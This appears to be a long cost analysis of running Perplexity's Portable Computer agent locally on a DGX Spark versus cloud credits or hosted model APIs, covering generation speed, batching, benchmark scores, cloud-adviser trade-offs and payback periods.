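The last figure comes from Nvidia's own test with multi-token prediction. For a single user, a fast card with 32 GB of memory can run a model much faster than a desktop machine with 128 GB, as long as the model and the context fit on the card.

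Reading adds little time if the server stores its earlier work. In the twenty-step example from the first section, only about 45,000 of the 480,000 tokens that the agent read were new. At 2,300 tokens a second, reading the new tokens takes 20 seconds, while rereading everything at each step would take three and a half minutes. Rereading would hardly matter next to 42 minutes of writing, but it would add a third to a 10-minute task.

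The server can reuse stored work only while the beginning of the context stays the same. When Portable Computer's harness summarises a long context, the server has to process the new version from the point where it first differs from the old one. Processing up to 100,000 tokens could take about 40 seconds each time. The formula also leaves out web searches, code the agent runs, and time spent waiting for the user to approve a request.

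### The cost of a million tokens

Cloud providers usually quote prices per million tokens, so it helps to express the cost of the machine in the same way. Let *P* be its purchase price in dollars, minus whatever the owner gets for it at the end, and *D* the number of days it is in service. Utilisation, *u*, is here the share of the time that the machine spends writing. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the hardware cost per million output tokens is

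1,000,000 × *P* / (86,400 × *D* × *S* × *u*)

A DGX Spark bought for $6,995 and used for three years, with no resale value, costs $6.39 a day. Running nonstop at 12 tokens a second, it could generate 1.04 million tokens a day, at a cost of $6.16 per million. At a tenth of that output, the cost rises to about $62 per million. At the old list price of $4,699, the costs per million would have been $4.14 and $41.

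| Writing speed | 128 GB at $6,995, full use | 128 GB at $6,995, one-tenth use | 64 GB at $4,999, full use | 64 GB at $4,999, one-tenth use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens/s | $6.16 | $61.61 | $4.40 | $44.03 |
| 48 tokens/s | $1.54 | $15.40 | $1.10 | $11.01 |
| 60 tokens/s | $1.23 | $12.32 | $0.88 | $8.81 |

Electricity adds comparatively little. At 12 tokens a second and 160 watts, generating a million tokens takes 23 hours and uses 74 cents of electricity. At a tenth of full utilisation, the cost per million tokens rises to about $2.40, because the machine also draws power while it sits idle for most of the day.

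No single user will reach full utilisation, since an agent also spends time reading, running tools and waiting for instructions. Even one-tenth utilisation would require 2.4 hours of writing every day, including weekends. At 12 tokens a second, that is between three and four tasks of 30,000 tokens a day, and the hardware would cost about $1.85 per task. Someone who runs one such task each weekday would complete 780 in three years, at about $9 each.

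A faster model reduces the cost per task only if the owner also runs more tasks. If someone switches from Qwen to Nemotron and still runs one task a day, each task finishes sooner, but the machine still costs $6,995 and completes 780 tasks. For light users, it is therefore important to estimate the number of tasks carefully before buying.

Once the machine is paid for, each additional task costs only the two cents of electricity it uses. The owner can afford to try things that would be wasteful in the cloud, such as running a task three times and keeping the best result.

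### Batching

A server can batch several requests so that they share each fetch of parameters. It fetches a group of parameters, uses them to work out the next token of every request in progress, and then moves on to the next group. In older systems, every request in a batch had to wait for the longest one to finish. vLLM instead adds and removes requests after each token, so a short request can leave the batch when it finishes and another can take its place.

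Shahizat's main test ran sixteen requests together on one DGX Spark, with prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. The machine generated 132 tokens a second in total, or about 8 per request. The total was about eleven times its speed on a single request without multi-token prediction. At that rate, sixteen tasks of 30,000 tokens would all finish in about an hour, compared with eleven hours if they ran one after another at 12 tokens a second. Running them together would cut the hardware cost at full utilisation from $6.16 to 56 cents per million tokens.

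Agents will usually gain less from running requests together, because their contexts are longer. Requests can share the model's parameters, but the machine has to read and store each request's context separately. Shahizat's total fell to 88 tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. In Nvidia's tests with prompts of 32,000 tokens, four tasks together took 2.6 times as long as one, so the machine did only about 1.5 times as much work per hour.

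Multi-token prediction also reduces the gain from batching, because both use arithmetic capacity that a single request leaves idle. In OpenZeka's test, going from one request to eight increased total output 4.6 times, from 48 to about 221 tokens a second. According to the anonymous post about llama.cpp, another server program, multi-token prediction slowed the machine down when several requests ran together.

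Speed also depends on the server software. In the forum owner's tests, Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, generated no more tokens a second in total when handling eight requests at once than when handling one. On the same hardware, vLLM reached totals of 289 to 313 tokens a second on three of the four models tested, although these varied by as much as 30% between runs.

Data centres benefit most from batching because their thousands of customers send enough requests to fill a batch at almost any moment, and customers in different time zones keep the machines busy at night. Data-centre chips also have much higher memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 8,000 GB per second, 29 times the bandwidth of the DGX Spark. Such chips cost far more than a desktop machine, but each one serves many people and is seldom idle.

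Someone working alone rarely has sixteen tasks ready at once. The best opportunity is a large job that divides into independent parts, such as the sixty supplier contracts in the previous section. Even then, the user gains only if the app sends several requests to the model together instead of processing the contracts one at a time.

### Waiting, upkeep, faults and resale

The time people spend waiting can cost more than the machine. If someone whose time is worth $40 an hour sits through a 42-minute task, the wait costs $28. If they do other work in the meantime, or run the task overnight, it costs almost nothing. Slow local models therefore suit jobs a user can hand over completely, but not work that needs a correction every few minutes. The machine is fairly quiet under load. Tom's Hardware measured 37.5 decibels close to it, in a room with a background level of 33, though one corner of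 the case became too hot to touch comfortably.

Upkeep is hard to predict. The forum owner found that one model ran at 1.1 tokens a second with the wrong software component and at 77.1 with the right one. Three other models had seemed unable to use tools until the owner corrected the server's settings. Portable Computer's users avoid most of this work, but they still have to deal with updates, full disks and broken connections. An hour of upkeep a month, valued at $40, would add $1,440 over three years, about a fifth of the price of the 128 GB machine.

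When the machine breaks down, its owner must pay for cloud work again or wait for a repair. Nvidia's warranty on its own version of the DGX Spark covers manufacturing defects and component failures, but only for the original owner. Dell, Asus and other partners set their own warranty terms, which are worth comparing along with the prices.

Reselling the machine lowers the cost. If the owner sells a $6,995 machine for $2,800 after three years, the net cost falls to $4,195, or $3.83 a day. For a machine running nonstop at 12 tokens a second, that cuts the hardware cost from $6.16 to $3.69 per million tokens. The memory shortage could help sellers, and someone who bought a DGX Spark for $3,999 in 2025 may already be able to sell it for about what they paid. A buyer at $6,995 takes a bigger risk, because prices could fall once new memory factories open, newer machines may have much more bandwidth,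 and the warranty on Nvidia's own version ends when the machine is resold.

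## How well the local model does the work

A failed local task uses no credits, but if someone whose time is worth $40 an hour spends ten minutes fixing it, the failure costs $6.67, which is more than many cloud tasks cost. Whether local work saves money depends on how often the 27-billion-parameter model produces a usable result. Most of the evidence comes from Perplexity, which reported scores on four benchmarks when it launched Portable Computer.

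### Fitting the harness to a small model

Most agent harnesses are built for frontier models, the most capable available, which can handle very long contexts, choose among many tools and plan far ahead. Small models struggle with all three, according to the research paper Perplexity published at the launch. Nuñez reports that the company therefore designed the harness and the model together. Much of the design is meant to keep the context short, because Qwen 3.8 27B performs worse beyond about 100,000 tokens, well short of its advertised context window.

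Cutting 5,000 tokens from the standing instructions saves 200,000 tokens of reading over a forty-step task and leaves a small model with fewer rules to follow.

Tool descriptions also take up context. Many agents reach services such as Gmail through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which the model receives a description of every available tool. If two services offer forty tools in total and each description takes 250 tokens, the descriptions fill 10,000 tokens of context at every step, even in a task that involves no email, and the model has to pick the right tool from forty. Perplexity instead turned its Gmail and GitHub connectors into command-line tools, which the model runs by writing a short line of text. The model then needs only a few core tools and a brief note that the others exist.

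Longer instructions sit in "skills", which Deutscher describes as collections of files with guidance and other material for one kind of work. The first skills cover areas such as online research, data science and coding. The harness unloads a skill after use, so advice on analysing data doesn't take up space in the context while the agent searches the web. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on agents in software companies, similarly argues that an agent needs only the information relevant to its current decision, and that loading an organisation's whole knowledge base into the context does more harm than good.

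Some tasks don't fit in the context window. Sixty supplier contracts of 5,000 tokens each come to 300,000 tokens, which exceeds even the advertised window. When the harness summarises older material, the small model may leave out a detail that matters later, such as an exception to a penalty clause, and can then recover it only by reopening the file. Users can reduce this risk by telling the agent to enter each contract's dates in a spreadsheet before opening the next one.

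Perplexity also added what Nuñez calls self-verification hooks, which monitor the health of a task, and Deutscher mentions a mechanism that checks the accuracy of answers. A hook is code that the harness runs at set points. It could detect, for example, that the agent keeps repeating a failing command or has not created the file the user asked for. The checks use some tokens, but they save more if they stop a hopeless run early. They are probably worse at catching a plausible but wrong figure. If the same model checks its own reading of a contract clause, it may well repeat its mistake.

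Perplexity's reported scores are for the complete harness, so they don't show how much each feature helps. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe their own harness for small models. They published its code, the tasks, the scoring program and the record of each run in their additional experiments, some of which switched off individual mechanisms. Anyone can rerun those tests, which is not yet possible with Perplexity's.

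Perplexity adapted both the model and the software around it. It trained PPLX 27B on synthetic tasks modelled on how people use Computer, with no real user data, according to Build Fast with AI's *Perplexity Portable Computer Review* (2026). This training should make the model better at using Computer's tools, though not necessarily at working in another harness.

### Scores on office work, web research and documents

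Perplexity compared Portable Computer with two open-source alternatives. Pi is a deliberately minimal harness, and Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a general-purpose agent that Nvidia says has millions of users. The table shows the scores that TechSpot reported from Perplexity's tests.

| Benchmark | Portable Computer | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench (office work) | 82.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
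| BrowseComp (web research) | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 (visual documents) | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

The Local Knowledge Work Bench is Perplexity's own set of 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. All three scores in the first row come from Qwen 3.8 27B, so the differences between them reflect the harnesses and their tools. With PPLX 27B, Portable Computer's score rose to 85.4%.

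It is unclear how Perplexity graded these tasks, but it must have given partial credit, averaged several runs, or both. A single round of pass-or-fail marking could not have produced the 82.6% score, because passing 43 of the 53 tasks would give 81.1% and passing 44 would give 83.0%. The other three scores also fall between possible pass-or-fail results.

A score of 82.6% could mean that most reports were perfect and a few were useless, or that nearly every report was about four-fifths right. In the first case, the user could keep most of the work as it is, but in the second they would have to correct almost every report, and finding the errors may take longer than fixing them.

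Each task is worth 1.9 points, so small gaps mean little. PPLX 27B leads the ordinary Qwen model by the equivalent of one and a half tasks, and Portable Computer leads Pi by fewer than three. Suppose each task was simply passed or failed, and Portable Computer and Pi got different results on ten of the 53. A lead of this size would mean that Portable Computer passed about six or seven of those ten, and a fair coin often lands heads six or seven times in ten tosses. Partial credit and repeated runs would make the scores somewhat steadier, but a five-point lead on 53 tasks would still be weak evidence that one harness is better.

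PPLX 27B also used more tokens than the ordinary model, 678,000 compared with 520,000. These are probably averages per task. If so, they must consist mainly of text that the model read, counted again each time it reread it, because writing 520,000 tokens at 48 tokens a second would take three hours, and the whole benchmark would take almost a week. PPLX 27B scored 2.8 points higher with 30% more tokens. The extra tokens use none of the user's credits, but they may make tasks take longer.

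Another reason for caution about PPLX 27B is that Perplexity wrote both the training tasks and the benchmark, probably with the same kinds of customer in mind. A model can do well on such a test because it was trained on similar tasks, and then do less well on files from other kinds of user. According to a MarkTechPost article on the site gmagazine, Perplexity plans to release the benchmark, which would let others check the results. At the end of August, Build Fast with AI knew of no independent reproduction.

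BrowseComp gives stronger evidence because it has 1,266 questions, whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. With that many questions, luck typically moves a score by only about 1.3 points, so it cannot explain Portable Computer's 16.5-point lead over Pi. Portable Computer also took 51% less time than Pi and used 70% fewer tokens. However, web research depends heavily on the search tool, and Perplexity is a search company. If Pi and Hermes had to use a weaker search service, part of the lead comes from the service rather than the harness.

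The widest gaps are on ParseBench-100, which tests how well an agent understands documents as images, including their layout. Portable Computer scored 65.1% and Pi scored 13.9%. If Pi was running the same model, it may have had no good way to pass page images to the model. The result is encouraging for people who work with PDFs, but Portable Computer's score is still too low to trust its reading of scanned contracts without checking it.

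None of these three comparisons includes Computer, the cloud agent that Portable Computer is supposed to replace. They suggest that Perplexity's harness is a good way to run a small model, but a subscriber deciding whether to move work off the cloud needs to know how Computer would have done on the same 53 tasks. Of the four benchmarks, only the coding test includes a leading cloud model for comparison.

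Hardware could also affect the scores. The Qwen model that Perplexity ships is a 17.4 GB download, and MarkTechPost describes it as compressed to three bits per parameter. At three bits, 27 billion parameters would take up about 10 GB, so the download must keep some parts at higher precision or include other components. Strong compression can make a model less accurate. Perplexity ran the office benchmark on a DGX Spark, which has plenty of memory for the context. On a 24 GB graphics card, the model would leave less than 7 GB for everything else, and the agent might do worse on long tasks.

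### Coding with and without a cloud adviser

Terminal Bench 2.1 tests agents on command-line tasks, such as writing and repairing software. Perplexity used it to test three setups. In the first, the local Qwen model worked alone. In the second, Qwen could get advice on difficult steps from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic cloud model. In the third, Opus 5 did everything.

| Set-up | Success rate | Cloud cost per task | Cloud cost per success |
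|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 59.6% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Local model with Opus 5 as adviser | 73.0% | $0.415 | $0.57 |
| Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.79 |

The last column divides the cost of a task by its success rate. The dollar figures are Perplexity's estimates, and subscribers might pay a different amount in credits. Stronger cloud models have come out since August, so a new test would probably show a wider gap between the local model and the best cloud model, unless the local model has improved too.

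Cost per success ignores the consequences of failures. By that measure, the adviser looks like a good compromise and the local model looks unbeatable, but so would any free model that succeeded on only one task in a hundred.

A fairer comparison adds the cost of dealing with each failure. Let *c* be the cloud cost of a task, *p* the success rate and *F* what it costs the user when a task fails. The average cost per task is then

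*c* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

On these figures, the local model alone is cheapest when a failure costs less than $2.85, which is a little over four minutes of work at $40 an hour. Opus 5 alone is cheapest when a failure costs more. The adviser is never the cheapest of the three. Compared with the local model alone, it raises the success rate by 13.4 points for an extra $0.415, or $3.10 for each extra success. Opus 5 raises it by 22.8 points for an extra $0.65, or $2.85 for each extra success.

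These thresholds apply to short coding tasks that cost 65 cents in the cloud. Computer's office tasks cost more, which favours local work, and the local model may come closer to matching the cloud agent on them.

### Simpler ways to divide the work

The adviser should at least do better than chance, since it helps with the steps that the local model finds hard. A simple way to test this is to imagine a user who picks 59% of the tasks at random, sends them to Opus 5 from start to finish, and leaves the other 41% to the local model. The expected success rate is

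0.59 × 82.4% + 0.41 × 59.6% = 73.0%

The random split matches the adviser's score at a cloud cost of 0.59 × $0.65, or about $0.38 a task, which is about three cents less than the adviser costs. The adviser closed 59% of the gap between the two models for 64% of the price of Opus 5.

A difference of three cents is too small to prove that the adviser is worse value than sending whole tasks at random. Version 2.0 of Terminal Bench had 89 tasks, and version 2.1 probably has the same number, because the local scores of 59.6% and 73.0% correspond to 53 and 65 successes out of 89. With that many tasks, luck typically moves a score of 73.0% by about 4.7 points. If the adviser's true success rate were that much higher, a random split would cost $0.52 to match it, making the adviser better value, but if the rate were that much lower, a random split would cost only $0.25. The test therefore provides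 no evidence that asking for advice on hard steps is better value than a random split.

Trying every task locally first could be much cheaper than either. The local model fails on 40.4% of the tasks, so if the user noticed every failure and sent only those tasks to Opus 5, the average cloud cost would be 0.404 × $0.65, or about $0.26. The success rate should be at least 82.4%, because Opus 5 would still attempt every task the local model failed.

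The table compares the five options, assuming that each failed final result costs the user $10 (15 minutes at $40 an hour).

| Option | Success rate | Cloud cost per task | Cost per task including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 59.6% | almost nothing | $4.04 |
| Local model with adviser | 73.0% | $0.415 | $3.12 |
| Random 59% of tasks to Opus 5 | 73.0% | $0.38 | $3.08 |
| Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | $0.65 | $2.41 |
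| Local first, failures to Opus 5 | 82.4% or more | $0.26 | $2.02 or less |

The last row depends on two assumptions. One is that the failed tasks cost the average amount to run in the cloud. Tasks the local model fails are probably harder than average, so Opus 5 may need more steps for them. If each failed task cost $1, the average cloud cost across all tasks would be about $0.40, close to the adviser's. It could not exceed $0.65, the average cost of sending every task to Opus 5.

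The assumption that the user notices every failure without effort is more doubtful. A programmer can often run tests and see within seconds that the code does not work. A table of contract dates has no such test, and checking it properly may mean reading the contracts. If the user caught 59% of the failures and never resent good work by mistake, the success rate would still reach about 73%, for about $0.15 a task in cloud charges.

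Trying a task locally first also takes time, because if the local run fails, the user must then wait for the cloud run. *AgentStop* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which a supervisor program stops a local agent early when the run is likely to be wasted. The program was tested on web questions and coding tasks and is meant mainly to save energy on battery-powered devices. On a DGX Spark, which costs very little to power, the main benefit would be the time saved.

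### Mistakes that nobody notices

Small models can fail without any visible sign. *System 1 agents* (2026), a study of tool use in scientific and clinical work, found that local language models invented values in 5.5% to 19.7% of their tool calls. When a request left out a required value, the models made one up in up to 62.1% of cases. If the invented value has the right format, the tool runs normally and returns a normal-looking result based on an input the user never gave.

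Even at the lower rate, errors could accumulate over a long task. If 5.5% of calls contain an invented value and the errors are independent, an agent that makes twenty calls has about a two-in-three chance of at least one. Portable Computer's rate may be lower, since the study did not test its harness, and some invented values are harmless or are caught in a later step. Users still have good reason to put every necessary date, currency and file name in the request.

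It also shows a weakness in any system that relies on the local model to request help. The model has to detect that it is stuck, but after producing a false account number it may continue without sending that step to the adviser, which then cannot correct the mistake. This may be one reason the adviser did no better than a random split, although Perplexity's scores alone cannot confirm it.

### What the adviser's price buys

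Privacy may justify paying for an adviser that does no better than chance, because the adviser sees only the passage the user approves. In both the random split and the local-first approach, Opus 5 takes over whole tasks, so the user has to give it the files.

This protection costs about three cents more per task than the random split, which a law firm or an accountant would gladly pay. It costs about 15 cents more than an ideal local-first approach, which is still very little if the alternative is uploading a client's tax returns. For a programmer working on open-source code, the protection has almost no value because the code is already public.

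Besides acting as an adviser, a cloud model can write a program that works on the user's files locally. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) tests this design. The cloud model writes the program from the user's request without seeing the data. The program then runs on the user's device and calls a small local model whenever it needs to interpret text. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, this raised success rates by 2.2 to 14.9 points compared with running such programs without a local model. The design leaves planning, which is hard for small models, to the cloud model. In Portable Computer, the local model both plans and interprets text, and it calls the adviser only when it is stuck. Perplexity has not reported a comparison of the two designs.

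### Reports from users

Independent hands-on tests of Portable Computer are hard to find. HotHardware saw a demonstration and promised further coverage once it had tried the software itself. Quijano announced that Jon Peddie Research would test Portable Computer on a DGX Spark. Neither seems to have published results. Build Fast with AI's review rates the product 8.3 out of 10 overall and 7.5 for coding, but it describes no tests and cites only launch material and press coverage, so its ratings add no evidence to Perplexity's scores.

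People who have tried the underlying model are mostly positive. The software developer Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B excellent but complained that it "defaults to wildly overthinking things". Long reasoning that would add to a cloud bill instead makes the user wait longer on a DGX Spark. At the cautious speed of 12 tokens a second, every 10,000 unnecessary tokens add about 14 minutes. Perplexity may have changed this default in its harness, which a user can check by timing a simple task.

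The venture capitalist Tunguz, in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes Neither Does AI*, compared the model with DeepSeek V4, a cloud model roughly 28 times its size, on 25 tasks from his own work. The tasks included researching start-ups, summarising articles and transcribing podcasts, and a language model graded the answers. Tunguz concludes that a small model can make up for its more limited knowledge by reasoning for longer. That fits Willison's complaint, since some of the apparent overthinking may be why the answers are good. Each of the 25 tasks is worth four points, so the test could miss a fairly large difference in quality.

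Sagrista's *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* reported similar experiences in May with Qwen 3.6 27B, the previous version of the model. Sagrista found that, with the right tools, it came very close to much larger models despite knowing less about many subjects. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by Stanford's Hazy Research, says that local systems can now answer most of the queries people send to personal agents. But Hazy Research develops such a system itself, and many of those queries are probably much simpler than building a financial model from a folder of documents.

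These reports make it plausible that the local model is good enough for a lot of everyday work. All of them involved other software, though, and enthusiasts who run models at home may put up with faults that would annoy an office worker.

### Testing one's own tasks

A trial on the user's own work is more useful than any of these scores. It requires a suitable machine, preferably one the user already owns or can borrow, and records of past Computer tasks. Thirty tasks are enough to show a large difference in quality.

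1. **Choose the tasks at random.** Take every third or fourth task from the past few months, including dull ones and ones that went badly. Set aside those that produced images or video, which the local models cannot do, and note what share of the credits they used. Picking tasks that seem suitable for a local model would make the results look better than everyday use.

2. **Write down what counts as usable before running anything.** For the supplier contracts, this might be that every renewal date is correct and no contract is missing. For a market report, it might be that every figure has a source and the conclusion follows from the figures. It helps to ask for references in the output. In one of its sample tasks for Portable Computer, Nvidia has the agent cite the exact file and page for every figure, which makes checking much faster.

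3. **Run each task locally and refuse all requests for cloud help.** Use the original wording and files. Record how long the task takes and whether the agent asks for help. If the original cloud results are still available, use them for the comparison, since running thirty complex tasks again would cost roughly $105 to $285. Old results may come from weaker cloud models, so it is worth repeating a few of them.

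4. **Grade the results blind.** Ask a colleague to remove anything that reveals where each result came from and to shuffle them. The grader then marks each one as usable, usable after correction, or useless. A judge model can do a first pass, as in Tunguz's test, but a person should check a sample of its grades because it may favour long and confident answers.

5. **Time the corrections.** Bring each result up to the standard from step 2 and record the minutes. If a result is useless, count the time it took to discover this and the cost of redoing the task.

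6. **Repeat the failed tasks with cloud help switched on.** Record how many requests the agent makes, what they cost in credits, how long it takes to read and approve them, and whether the result is now usable.

The records from step 3 also show whether the agent requests help when it needs it. Suppose the local model fails on nine of the thirty tasks and requests help on four of those nine. The user would have had to find the other five failures by checking. If it also requested help on six tasks that it then completed without any, six of its ten requests were unnecessary. With requests that unreliable, the user would do better to decide in advance which kinds of task go to the cloud.

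The quality comparison depends only on the tasks where one version was usable and the other was not. If there are six such tasks and the cloud version was the usable one in all six, the difference is probably real, since a fair coin has only a 1 in 64 chance of landing heads six times in a row. If the cloud version was the usable one in four and the local version in two, the trial shows no clear difference. A small difference may still exist, because with thirty tasks luck typically moves an 80% success rate by about seven points.

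The correction times matter more to the budget than the success rates do. A local task saves money only if the extra time spent on it costs less than the credits it saves:

extra minutes < credits saved in dollars × 60 / hourly value of the person's time

If someone's time costs $40 an hour, running a $3 cloud task locally saves money only if it takes less than four and a half extra minutes of their attention. For a $9.50 task, the limit is about 14 minutes. Calculating this separately for each kind of task is best, because an average can hide that the local model handles summaries well but its financial analysis costs more to correct than the credits are worth.

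## When the machine pays for itself

At Perplexity's prices, a $6,995 DGX Spark pays for itself within three years if its owner would otherwise spend about $340 a month on credits and can move 60% of that work to the machine. But the saving comes from avoiding Perplexity's credit prices, which a user can also do without buying hardware. Hosting companies rent out the same language model for about ten cents a task, and a machine that serves one person can rarely match that price.

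### The payback formula

The payback period in months is

*H* / (*B* × *m* − *r*)

where *H* is the price of the hardware, *B* is what the user spends on cloud credits each month, *m* is the share of that spending that moves to the device, and *r* is the monthly cost of running the machine. If *B* × *m* is no larger than *r*, the machine never pays for itself.

A DGX Spark that works 2.4 hours a day uses about $8 of electricity a month, and the examples below allow $10. For someone who would subscribe to Perplexity only to use Portable Computer, the $20 for Pro triples the monthly running cost to $30.

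The share of spending moved to the machine is the hardest number to know because it depends on how well the local model handles the user's own tasks. Suppose someone runs twenty summaries at $2 each and ten pitch decks at $15 each every month, for a total of $190. If the summaries move to the machine and the decks stay in the cloud, two-thirds of the tasks have moved but only 21% of the spending. Each escalation, and each failed local task that the user repeats in the cloud, lowers the share further. A trial on past tasks gives a fair estimate of *m*, but it can't predict how much cloud work the user will want two years from now, so *B* is also partly a guess.

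### The price in credits

The simplest check is how many credits the money spent on the machine would buy. The table is based on Perplexity's rate of 100 credits to the dollar and DataCamp's test run, which used 225.71 credits.

| Machine | Credits | Months of a Max allowance | Runs like DataCamp's | Heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB at $4,699 (August price) | 469,900 | 47 | 2,081 | 206–537 |
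| 64 GB at $4,999 (October price) | 499,900 | 50 | 2,214 | 219–571 |
| 128 GB at $6,995 (October price) | 699,500 | 70 | 3,099 | 307–799 |

*Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* (Gangwar, 2026) put the necessary hardware at $5,000. That was about right in August, but $5,000 now buys only the 64 GB version. Someone who runs one task like DataCamp's every weekday would need almost twelve years to use up $6,995 worth of credits.

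Even so, the table makes the machine look like a better deal than it is. It counts every task as one that the local model finishes alone with a usable result, and it leaves out the cost of electricity and the timing of the payments. A user can buy credits a few at a time and stop after six months, but the buyer of a machine pays everything on the first day. In a savings account at 4% interest, $6,995 would earn about $23 a month.

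But for some people, the table makes the machine look worse than it is. It shows forty-seven or seventy months of a Max allowance, while someone who buys $1,000 of credits a month and can move 60% of the work recovers $6,995 in a year. And if a firm isn't allowed to send its clients' files to the cloud at all, local work replaces hours of someone's time rather than credits, and those hours are usually worth much more.

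### Three users

A Pro subscriber who buys $200 of credits a month and moves 60% of that spending to a DGX Spark saves $120 a month in credits. Running the machine costs $10 a month, so the net saving is $110. The payback period is 64 months for the 128 GB version and 45 months for the 64 GB version. Someone who paid $4,699 in August would need 43 months to recover the price.

Over three years, the 128 GB machine saves the subscriber $3,960, so the purchase breaks even only if the machine resells for at least $3,035, or 43% of its price. That is possible but depends heavily on the price of memory. According to HP, memory made up about 35% of the cost of building a PC in February, compared with 15–18% a quarter earlier, Tom's Hardware reports.

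A Max subscriber who uses all 10,000 monthly credits would save $180 a month by switching to Pro, which would have covered the machine's August price in 26 months, before running costs. But the subscriber would lose the credits and Max's other benefits, and Pro with the same number of bought credits costs only $120 a month without a machine. Compared with that bill, the hardware takes much longer to pay off. The table gives the payback period for the 128 GB version, with the 64 GB version in brackets.

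| Work moved to the machine | New monthly cost | Payback compared with Max | Payback compared with Pro and bought credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $30 | 41 months (29) | 78 months (56) |
| 60% | $70 | 54 months (38) | 140 months (100) |

The last column shows what the machine itself contributes.

Running the agent locally is most likely to save money for someone who already subscribes and owns a suitable graphics card, such as a GeForce RTX 3090 or 4090. With no hardware to buy, they come out ahead as soon as the credits they save are worth more than the electricity the agent uses. If the whole PC draws 600 watts while the model runs, an hour of work costs 12 cents. Leaving an otherwise idle PC on all month for scheduled tasks costs about $11 to $15.

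An owner who keeps a graphics card only to run the agent gives up the money from selling it. An RTX 5090 cost well over $4,000 in August, according to TechSpot (2026). If a used one would sell for $4,000, keeping it makes sense if the agent saves that much before the card loses most of its value. At $110 a month, that takes about three years. Owners who would keep the card for games or video editing anyway do not need to count its resale value.

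A card owner without a Perplexity subscription can run the same Qwen model on the same card with Pi or Hermes Agent, the open-source harnesses from Perplexity's tests. Pro costs $240 a year and offers an easier installation and a harness that scored five to nine points higher on Perplexity's own office benchmark.

### How much a user has to spend

Turning the formula round gives the monthly spending at which a machine pays for itself within its working life:

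*B* = (*H* / months of use + *r*) / *m*

The table assumes $10 a month in running costs and no resale value.

| Machine and length of use | 40% moved | 60% moved | 80% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB, two years | $754 | $502 | $377 |
| 128 GB, three years | $511 | $341 | $255 |
| 128 GB, five years | $316 | $211 | $158 |
| 64 GB, two years | $546 | $364 | $273 |
| 64 GB, three years | $372 | $248 | $186 |
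| 64 GB, five years | $233 | $156 | $117 |

A budget of $341 a month covers either about 151 runs like DataCamp's, or seven every working day, or 15 to 39 heavy tasks. If each of the 91 monthly runs that move to the DGX Spark takes 42 minutes, the machine works about two hours a day, so speed should not be an obstacle at this level.

Five years is a long time to rely on one machine for this kind of work. The hardware may well last, but local models and the memory they need could change a lot, and Perplexity would have to keep supporting the GB10 chip throughout.

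### Renting the same model

All these calculations compare the machine's cost with that of Perplexity's credits, which pay for larger models and for the company's search, storage and other services. To find out whether the machine saves money on computing, a buyer has to compare its cost with the price of running the same model elsewhere. Vercel, a cloud company with an interest in the answer, says of self-hosting in general that most comparisons make owning hardware look better than it is because they use the prices of frontier models.

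Because Qwen 3.8 27B is an open-weight model, any company with suitable servers can sell access to it by the token. In late November 2026, the *Qwen* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to such companies, listed 23 of them. They charged between $0.035 and $0.99 per million tokens read and between $0.449 and $3.20 per million written. Most charged less for text their servers had already processed, which matters a lot for agents. Weighted by each host's share of the traffic, the prices customers actually paid averaged about 7 cents per million tokens read and $2.08 per million written.

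The twenty-step task from the first section can serve as the unit of comparison. The agent reads 480,000 tokens, of which about 435,000 are repeats, and is assumed to write 30,000. The total of 510,000 is close to the 520,000 tokens that Perplexity reported for its office benchmark, if that figure is an average per task. At OpenRouter's average prices, reading costs 3.3 cents and writing costs 6.2 cents, for a total of about 9.5 cents.

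Prices vary by host. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.8-27B* offers a promotional 25% discount, while Doubleword's *Qwen3.8 27B* gives no discount on repeated text. Some larger models cost less. Willison reported in August that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 304 billion parameters, cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written. At 167 GB, it is too large for a DGX Spark.

| Host and model | Reading, per million | Repeated text, per million | Writing, per million | Example task |
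|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra, Qwen, promotional | $0.15 | $0.038 | $1.875 | 8 cents |
| DeepInfra, Qwen, regular | $0.20 | $0.05 | $2.50 | 11 cents |
| Doubleword, Qwen, real-time | $0.45 | $0.45 | $3.00 | 31 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, August | $0.14 | no discount assumed | $0.27 | 8 cents |

For work that can wait up to 24 hours, Doubleword charges $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. This can replace leaving a DGX Spark on overnight when the questions are independent, such as one about each of sixty supplier contracts. With 5,000 tokens per contract and 500 per answer, the whole job would cost 12 cents. The rate suits few agent tasks, because an agent needs the answer to one request before it can send the next. A twenty-step task could take weeks.

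### How busy the machine would have to be

At 12 tokens a second, a DGX Spark running nonstop would finish 34 of the example tasks a day. Over three years, the 128 GB version costs $6.39 a day to own and 77 cents a day to power at that level of use. Each task therefore costs 21 cents, about twice the average hosted price. At this speed, the machine costs more per task than the hosted average however much it is used.

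A faster set-up can pay for itself, but only if it has a lot of work to do. Each task moved from a host to the machine saves about nine cents after electricity. Owning the machine and leaving it switched on costs $6.58 a day, so it breaks even only if it is fast enough to complete more than 70 tasks a day and has that many to do.

| Writing speed | Most tasks in a day | Break-even utilisation, 128 GB | Break-even utilisation, 64 GB |
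|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens/s, one task at a time | 34 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 48 tokens/s, one task at a time | 134 | 54% | 39% |
| 132 tokens/s in total, sixteen tasks together | 350 | 20% | 15% |

OpenZeka and shahizat measured the speeds in the lower two rows using short prompts, so real agents would probably need more of the day. Even at 20% utilisation, the owner would have to come up with 70 tasks every day, including weekends, and have a use for the results.

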